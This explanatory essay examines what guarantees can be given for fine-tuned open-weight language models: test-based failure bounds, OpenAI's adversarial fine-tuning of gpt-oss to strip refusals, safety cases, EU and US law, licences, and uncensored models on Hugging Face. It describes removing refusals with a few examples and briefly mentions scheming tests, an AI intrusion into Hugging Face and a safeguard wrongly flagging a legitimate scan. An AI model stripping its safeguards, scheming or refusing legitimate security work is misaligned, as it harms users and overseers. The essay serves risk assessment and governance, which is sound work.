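Suppose the garden centre asks the furniture retailer to guarantee that its chatbot is safe. The retailer could offer any of four things that people call guarantees, but they support very different conclusions. It could offer a mathematical proof that the chatbot never does some forbidden thing. It could report the results of many tests, which put an upper limit on how often the chatbot is likely to fail. It could pass on OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous anyone could make gpt-oss. Or it could sign a contract that sets out what it will do or pay if something goes wrong.

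Most assurances about language models are test results or contracts, and a few are worst-case estimates. Proofs cover only narrow facts, such as the probability that two sets of weights match by chance. For small image classifiers, researchers can also prove that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Proving that a chatbot never helps a poisoner would require a mathematical definition of "help" that covers every wording in every language, which nobody has.

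### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the retailer sends its chatbot 3,000 test prompts and finds no harmful answers. Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate on prompts of that kind. The chance of N clean answers in a row is

(1 − p)ᴺ

The 95 percent limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the chatbot passes all 3,000 trials, the retailer can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of such prompts. When no trial fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

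The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the retailer wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, it may have little more than 100 independent trials, and the limit would be closer to 3 percent. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.125 percent.

The result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested. If the retailer drew its prompts at random from customers' messages, the bound applies to messages like those. It doesn't cover someone looking for a weakness, who chooses prompts that ordinary customers never send and may get a harmful answer every time.

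### Why one training run voids the bound

The 3,000 answers came from one set of weights. Fine-tuning produces another set, and nothing in the calculation connects the two failure rates. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply this argument to the whole open ecosystem. A developer evaluates model A, and other people turn it into A₁, A₂ and so on. Some of these would have failed the same evaluation, and nothing ensures that anyone tests them before use. The gap between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models off public download sites, but the argument does not depend on that proposal.

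This evidence mostly concerns people who removed safeguards on purpose, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary tasks raised the average success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 32.2 to 39.9 percent across five model families.

A fine-tuner might hope to keep the old bound by changing the model very little. Information theory shows how little is enough. Let p be the old failure rate, q the new one, and D the average drift between the two models' complete answers to the test prompts, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Then

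q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

If the original failure rate p is 0.1 percent and the drift D is 0.02, the new failure rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, and if D is 1, it could be as high as 22 percent. Over a 200-token answer, a D of 1 is an average drift of 0.005 per token, which training on a shop's writing style could easily exceed. The true failure rate may not have risen at all, but the fine-tuner can't tell that from the old tests. Measuring D requires running the new model on the test prompts anyway, so the fine-tuner might as well check the answers.

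Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the base model provides little information about its derivatives. This seems right, though it does provide some. For example, a model that lacked knowledge of virology before a retailer fine-tuned it on data about sofa deliveries almost certainly still lacks it afterwards. This expectation is reasonable, but it has no confidence level attached.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that would state that it applies only to one release and one set of weights. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card, using new evaluations. Merging, distillation and alignment retraining would also require new tests.

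### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

A developer can't test fine-tuned versions that don't exist yet, but it can try to build the most dangerous ones itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker by retraining an open-weight model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately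 in cybersecurity.

Removing the refusals made a large difference in biology. On a long-answer test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20 percent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that task.

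The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

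The team also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology. But the other models had no browser or extra training, and when gpt-oss was tested without them too, another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated company networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early.

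OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. The study contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, an internal safety group reviewed the tests.

Unlike any test of the released version, this evidence covers derivatives that nobody has made yet. If a skilled team with OpenAI's methods and a large budget couldn't push the model past a certain level, most other people probably can't either.

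### How far the estimate can be trusted

The study reports one team's failed search, which can't show that a better one would also fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, that they used simple software around the model, and that they didn't try further pretraining on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was and so strengthens their conclusion about added risk.

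METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on another OpenAI model. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR counts eight. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

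METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for "High" biological capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds. That closeness matters because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests.

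The study also left out fine-tuners with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the retrained model. Someone could use that model as a better starting point for a weapon than the original, and OpenAI's estimate wouldn't apply to it.

A worst-case estimate also goes out of date, because people can run the 2025 weights with newer software. Wallace and colleagues mention an improvement they did not test, which is software that divides work among several agents. Many of the cyber failures involved managing time and tools, so better software might raise the scores even if the weights stay the same. The only way to find out is to repeat the study, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if the new result is alarming.

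Fasano and colleagues judge that by September 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, so an attacker now has little reason to start from gpt-oss. But comparing each new model with existing open models can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

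### Who has published a comparable test since

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In July, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. It reports no capabilities beyond those of existing open-weight models.

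Thinking Machines tested less than OpenAI did. It describes training the models to stop refusing, but not OpenAI's additional step of training them to be as skilled as possible in each dangerous field. It also reports its conclusion without scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the result was. However, four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage.

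Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published two cyber benchmark scores and had vetted security partners evaluate the model in the meantime. Two weeks of testing can find serious problems, but it doesn't give the public an estimate of what a hostile fine-tuner could achieve.

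CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers have no shared standard for what to test before releasing weights. It also reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, so OpenAI was right to assume that refusals wouldn't last.

### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain requires operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to write them. The format is useful for open-weight models because it shows which claims lose their support if a premise is false.

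A developer can argue that a closed model is safe by citing all its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can't rely on those safeguards for copies on other people's computers. It can only make narrower arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability in question even after hostile fine-tuning, that equally capable models are already available, or that society can cope with the harm.

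*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to specifying such a case. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which releases its own open-weight models. Under the framework, developers should assess a range of possible derivatives instead of one deployed system. A developer may publish the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its modified versions, including deliberately uncensored ones. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the framework recommends restricted or staged access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release.

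A safety case can't rely on most users lacking the skill to modify a model, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. The case therefore has to assume that ordinary users have access to the most dangerous published version of the model.

Each of the remaining premises can fail too. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability fails when a fine-tuner adds the missing knowledge, or perhaps when better software appears. The claim that others already offer the same ability still holds after fine-tuning if the derivative is no more capable than the original. A more capable derivative, like the one from METR's imaginary start-up, needs its own comparison. Society's ability to cope depends on factors that a model developer can't guarantee, such as how quickly companies patch their software.

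The retailer's safety case is easier to make because it covers only one chatbot, on one website, with one filter and no access to the payment system. The retailer has to argue that this chatbot is safe enough for people buying furniture, not that every derivative of gpt-oss-20b is harmless. The retailer also controls the server, so it can rely on filters, logs and an off switch. The case holds until the retailer changes the chatbot, and it doesn't cover what the garden centre does with the weights.

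### What a fine-tuner has to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model whenever they make a material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For the retailer, that rule might lead to the following plan, in which the numbers of prompts are only illustrative.

| What to test again | What may have changed | New prompts |
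|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | Refusals may have weakened | 3,000 in each language customers use |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The chatbot may refuse too much | 500 |
| Subjects close to the training data, such as refunds and customers' addresses | Bad habits or private details may appear only here | 500 |
| Instructions planted in emails or web pages | The chatbot may follow them | 500, if it reads such material |
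| Filters and monitors | They may misjudge the new version | None, since they can label the same answers |
| Dangerous knowledge | Training may have added some | Specialist tests, if the data touches weapons or hacking |

For a shop with customers in one language, this comes to 4,500 answers, without specialist tests. At 500 tokens each, a chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second would generate them in under 40 minutes. At one minute per answer, a person would need 75 hours, or about two working weeks, to judge them. An AI judge could do most of this work, but people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts, because every harmful answer it missed would weaken the bound.

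The retailer can learn more from the same work by running each prompt through both the original model and its own version. Suppose the verdicts differ on ten prompts, and the new version does worse on all ten. If fine-tuning were equally likely to improve or worsen an answer, this result would occur about once in 1,000 attempts. The comparison reveals a decline even when the prompts aren't typical of what customers send.

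Larger models cost more to retest. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 600 gigabytes of chip memory for the compressed version, so a fine-tuner would have to rent several high-end chips. The biology start-up's costs would be much higher. Its own training could invalidate OpenAI's worst-case estimate, so it would need a new one, and OpenAI's estimate assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars.

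Nobody is likely to test every derivative this thoroughly. The four small models in Han and Takahashi's survey alone had about 2,700 listed derivatives, and judging 4,500 answers from each would take one person about a century of full-time work. Tests that include hostile fine-tuning are harder still, because the tester has to choose the data, the training method and its settings. Casper and colleagues consider trying every combination computationally prohibitive. They list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, and note that even Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break its rules.

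### What stays unknown without the training history

The 3,000-trial bound holds however the model was trained, provided the garden centre draws fresh prompts from its own customers' messages and finds no failures. The centre doesn't need to know anything about the training data. This is the most useful evidence available to a deployer that can't get a training record.

Without records of a model's training data, a deployer can't rule out that the model was trained on a test's public prompts, which makes its published test results less reliable. This is a reason to test with unpublished prompts, as with guard models.

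A deployer can't tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it. A record of careful data filtering would be evidence that the model lacks it. Without that record, the deployer has to measure the knowledge directly, preferably after removing the model's refusals, which few organizations can or should do. The UK AI Security Institute argues that auditors of open-weight models need full access, because tests of inputs and outputs alone can't assess the risks of modification. Even with full access, auditors can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger they haven't tried.

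### Promises that people can keep

A contract can commit someone to act, although it can't make a model safe. The usual open-weight licences commit developers to very little. Inkling and gpt-oss, for example, are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides them "as is", without a warranty. The licence allows anyone who redistributes a model to offer a warranty at their own risk and charge for it, so a fine-tuner or host could offer one even though the developer doesn't.

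Few seem eager to guarantee how a retrained model will behave. Thinking Machines tells people who build on Inkling to evaluate it for their own use and to add filters and monitoring. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, repeats that advice and calls trustworthy AI a shared responsibility. Their position is sensible, since neither company can see what a fine-tuner will do, but it means the garden centre has no guarantee from anyone unless it asks for one.

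No party can honestly promise that a model will stay safe whatever others do to it, but each could make some of the promises below, which cover things that the party controls or has measured.

| Who promises | What they could honestly promise | What it rests on | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "This is the exact file we released." | A digital signature | When anyone changes the weights |
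| Developer | "The released version failed on fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts like these." | 3,000 clean, independent tests | At the first retraining |
| Developer | "With this budget and these methods, we couldn't make the model more dangerous than this." | A published worst-case study | When attackers have better tools, data or funding |
| Fine-tuner | "We started from this file and added the data described here." | Its own records | Never for this version, but it doesn't cover the original training data |
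| Fine-tuner | "Our version failed on fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts like our customers'." | Its own 3,000 clean tests | When the weights, instructions, tools or customers change |
| Fine-tuner | "We will retest every new version and tell you about faults we find." | A contract | When the contract ends |
| Host | "We run the version you tested and will warn you before changing it." | A contract and file checks | When the customer moves the model elsewhere |
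| Host | "Our filter checks every request we serve, and we can switch the model off." | Control of the servers | For any copy that runs elsewhere |

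## Who is responsible for a modified model?

Suppose a garden centre's chatbot tells a customer in Lyon to mix two weedkillers, and the fumes injure him. OpenAI trained the original model, a furniture retailer fine-tuned it, Hugging Face distributed the fine-tuned version, and the garden centre used it on its website. Which company is responsible depends on the law applied. Under the EU's AI Act, responsibility depends mainly on how much computation each company used, while under EU product liability law it depends on who made the product riskier. Licences and repository rules add duties, but they are seldom enforced.

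### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The AI Act puts most duties concerning models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it generates language or turns text into images or video. Giving a model away in the course of business counts as placing it on the market. When a developer uploads its model to a repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository.

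The EU AI Act partially exempts open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
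| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The training summary is still compulsory because, according to the guidelines, publishing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data.

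The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. OpenAI's model card reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip ran at half its top speed, as the guidelines assume in one example, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The total could be higher, because developers also have to count computation used to generate unpublished training data.

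### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

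The guidelines use the usual estimate of six operations per weight per training token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 7 trillion tokens, the sums are:

Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

One third of that: ≈ 10²⁴

Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than 200,000. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so they differ only in the number of tokens, and a fine-tuner would need about 2.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Ten million tokens, or roughly 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, is already a lot for a shop.

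If a fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Even the lower threshold is far more computation than the retailer would use.

Few companies exceed the threshold, but Cursor may have done so with Composer 2. If a Cursor employee's estimate is right, the company's own training was about nine times the threshold, which would make Cursor the provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

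A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner takes on all the safety duties and has to notify the Commission.

### What the threshold misses

The Commission chose computation because it is easy to estimate and roughly tracks how much new data a model has learned from. It is therefore a reasonable sign that a model has gained abilities, but a poor sign that it has lost safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Someone who did the same to an open-weight model and published the result would use far less computation than the threshold.

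The guidelines could be read more strictly, because the one-third compute threshold is only an "indicative criterion" and removing a very capable model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed that threshold. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

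Successive modifications create another gap. If three companies retrain a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original computation, they nearly double the total computation, but each company adds less than a third of the original amount.

For models with systemic risk, the original developer is probably responsible for some of the risk from modifications. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including attempts to remove refusals with little compute. If so, testing a model by fine-tuning it to be harmful, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss, may be close to a legal duty for the largest open-weight models. For smaller models, nobody is responsible under the Act's rules on models for what ordinary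 fine-tuning does to refusals.

### The chatbot, the Omnibus and enforcement

The Act also has rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the retailer's chatbot. The retailer can be the provider of a system however little it trained the model. For example, it has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. A provider's duties depend on the system's purpose, so if the retailer used the same model to rank job applicants, the system would count as high-risk and the retailer would face much heavier duties.

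The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk deadlines for those heavier duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The overview *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of which rolled back a rule already in force, so the duties of model providers, which date from August 2025, still apply. The one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act that the Omnibus amended.

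The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That includes ChatGPT, but national authorities would normally supervise the retailer's chatbot because its model came from OpenAI.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients, including companies that had not published a training summary.

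So far, the Commission's best-known inquiries concern closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their safety incidents. It also covers an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines, which suggests that the EU had not yet taken those steps.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". For an open-weight model, such an order could reach the developer's download page and the hosts, but not the copies people already have.

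Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so this deadline does not apply to gpt-oss.

### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August, citing three unnamed people, that the framework would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave out open-weight ones. The White House had not published the framework's text.

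If the report is right, an American company could publish a model's weights without even a voluntary federal review. Review before release matters more for open models because nobody can withdraw them. One could still justify skipping it because open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but that justification weakens as the gap narrows.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. A company that has published its models' weights cannot do this. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right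 chokepoints.

The most obvious time for the US government to impose restrictions is before a model is published. US export rules generally don't cover software and technology that are already public. After publication, the government could still restrict the sale or rental of chips, which would mainly hinder people running the largest models.

A ban on publishing weights would go further. In July 2024 another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The case for a ban depends on stopping the first release, since everything later is harder to control. An American ban would stop OpenAI and Thinking Machines, but not the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. To keep Chinese models out, the government would also have to ban downloading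 or using them, and enforce that against individual companies and people.

**State laws.** California has several laws that apply to modified models under different conditions. Its law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Fine-tuning counts towards this total, but only the developer's own computation is included, so the fine-tuning run in the 10-million-token example falls short by a factor of about 24 million.

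California's law on training data is much stricter towards fine-tuners. It treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use as a developer, including through retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The law has no computation threshold, so a furniture retailer that fine-tunes a chatbot on customer conversations and offers it to Californians may have to publish a description of that data. The EU would not require anything comparable.

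Under another California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The retailer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

### What licences demand, and who checks

The table compares four licences, including whether each would satisfy the EU's open-source exemption.

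| Licence | Main conditions for a fine-tuner | Open-source under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Inkling) | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | Show the model's name in very large commercial products | Probably, since this is a form of attribution |
| Gemma terms (Gemma 3) | Obey a list of prohibited uses and pass it on to others | Depends on whether the limits are proportionate to the risk |
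| Llama licence (Llama 4) | Obey a use policy, and get separate permission if the company had over 700 million monthly users at release | No, because of the user limit |

The guidelines allow a licence to forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A developer can therefore ban the use of its model for weapons and keep the exemption, but it loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or charges businesses.

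A use policy helps only if the developer can detect violations and act on them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use, but the company could do little beyond calling the work unauthorised.

Open-source licences rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program produces them automatically. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it.

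Licences have more effect on companies with a reputation to protect. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor acknowledged Kimi after its failure to do so became public, though it had permission to use the model and may not have broken any terms. An anonymous person who publishes a model without refusals has much less reason to worry about breaking a licence.

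California makes large providers of image, video or audio generators require their licensees to keep the system's ability to add hidden labels marking content as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

### What Hugging Face removes

Repositories also have their own rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* summarises those of Hugging Face, the largest repository. Before uploading anything that could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. The policy wording that ConductAtlas reproduces also prohibits malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

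It is less clear how this applies to a model whose refusals have been removed. Such a model may write malicious code when asked, but it also answers security researchers whom the original would have refused. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in the article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* in the publication Transformer, that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

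Other counts are consistent with this. WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories to study how people alter and redistribute such models. None of these figures is a count of distinct dangerous models, because uploaders choose their own tags and several entries may be compressed copies of the same derivative. But a search by tag also misses models whose makers didn't label them, including those that, like the retailer's, lost some refusals by accident.

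Taking down a modified model marketed for cyberattacks fits the approach that GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* describes for software. GitHub judges a project in context, looking at how its makers configure, describe and promote it. This spares researchers who publish a modified model for legitimate study. But it also lets an uploader avoid removal by deleting a sentence from the description, which leaves the weights just as useful to a criminal.

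When one host removes models, users can move them to another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to download the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. The users had time to do this because Civitai had announced the ban in advance.

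### Who pays when someone is hurt

The injured customer in Lyon would care more about compensation than about documentation duties. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly includes software. Under the directive, the customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage he suffered, but not that a manufacturer was careless.

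Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computation used in the modification is irrelevant, and the European Commission's guidelines state that they don't apply to liability. The retailer could therefore fine-tune a model with far too little computation to matter under the AI Act and still count as a manufacturer under the directive.

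Parties may disagree about what "foresee" covers. OpenAI published gpt-oss so that people could customise it, and tested what would happen if they removed its refusals. The retailer could therefore claim that OpenAI foresaw its changes and that they were not substantial. Courts have yet to decide such a case. They would first have to decide whether a free chatbot on a shop's website is a product, since the directive doesn't treat information by itself as one.

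OpenAI may have its own defence, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers a volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby. It less clearly covers a company whose free model promotes its other products. A business that builds free software into its own product is liable for faults in that software too.

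A modifier can also escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part it didn't touch. For example, a company that replaced a car's seats could use this defence if the brakes were faulty. The defence is harder to apply to a language model, because no separate part of the model handles advice about weedkiller, and training on conversations about sofas can change its answers about chemicals. The retailer's best evidence would be that the original gpt-oss-20b gives the same bad advice in response to the customer's question.

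If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. The "as is" clause in the Apache licence doesn't limit the customer's claim, because the directive overrides contract terms that would reduce an injured person's rights. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not a breach of privacy on its own. If the chatbot revealed a customer's address, data protection law would apply instead, and the retailer that trained on the old conversations would have to explain why it used them.

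Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A retailer that kept its training records and retested each version could disclose those records and test results.

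## What do open ecosystems gain and lose from each approach?

The furniture retailer could have rented a closed model from OpenAI instead of downloading gpt-oss-20b. It would have kept more of OpenAI's safeguards, but it would have had to send its customers' messages to OpenAI and accept the company's terms. Making open-weight models safer by making them more like closed ones takes away some of what the retailer gained by downloading.

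### What openness provides

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the main benefits of open-weight models. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to a task, it pays only for computing, and it keeps a version that the developer can't change or withdraw.

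There is fairly good evidence that open-weight models can cost less to use than closed ones. AISI compared prices for pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and GLM-5.2 at $6.12. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so a company that runs the model on its own chips may pay more or less. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says that companies in many sectors save money by using open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

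The amount of customisation is easier to measure than its value. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a figure of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are used.

Safety research depends heavily on open weights. Researchers needed them to test TAR, to find the internal features behind emergent misalignment and to build backdoor scanners. A closed developer can let researchers examine its weights, but it decides who gets access and can revoke it.

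Openness also gives countries and companies some independence. When US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June 2026, customers abroad had no recourse, but they would have kept a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. Gomes points out that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Most countries can't train a leading model, but many can run and adapt a smaller one that someone else trained.

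Open models can help defenders too. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence after OpenAI's models broke into some of its systems in July, because closed models had failed to help. The letter also describes a similar case, in which the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged its author's request to scan a program for security flaws.

### The case for tighter limits

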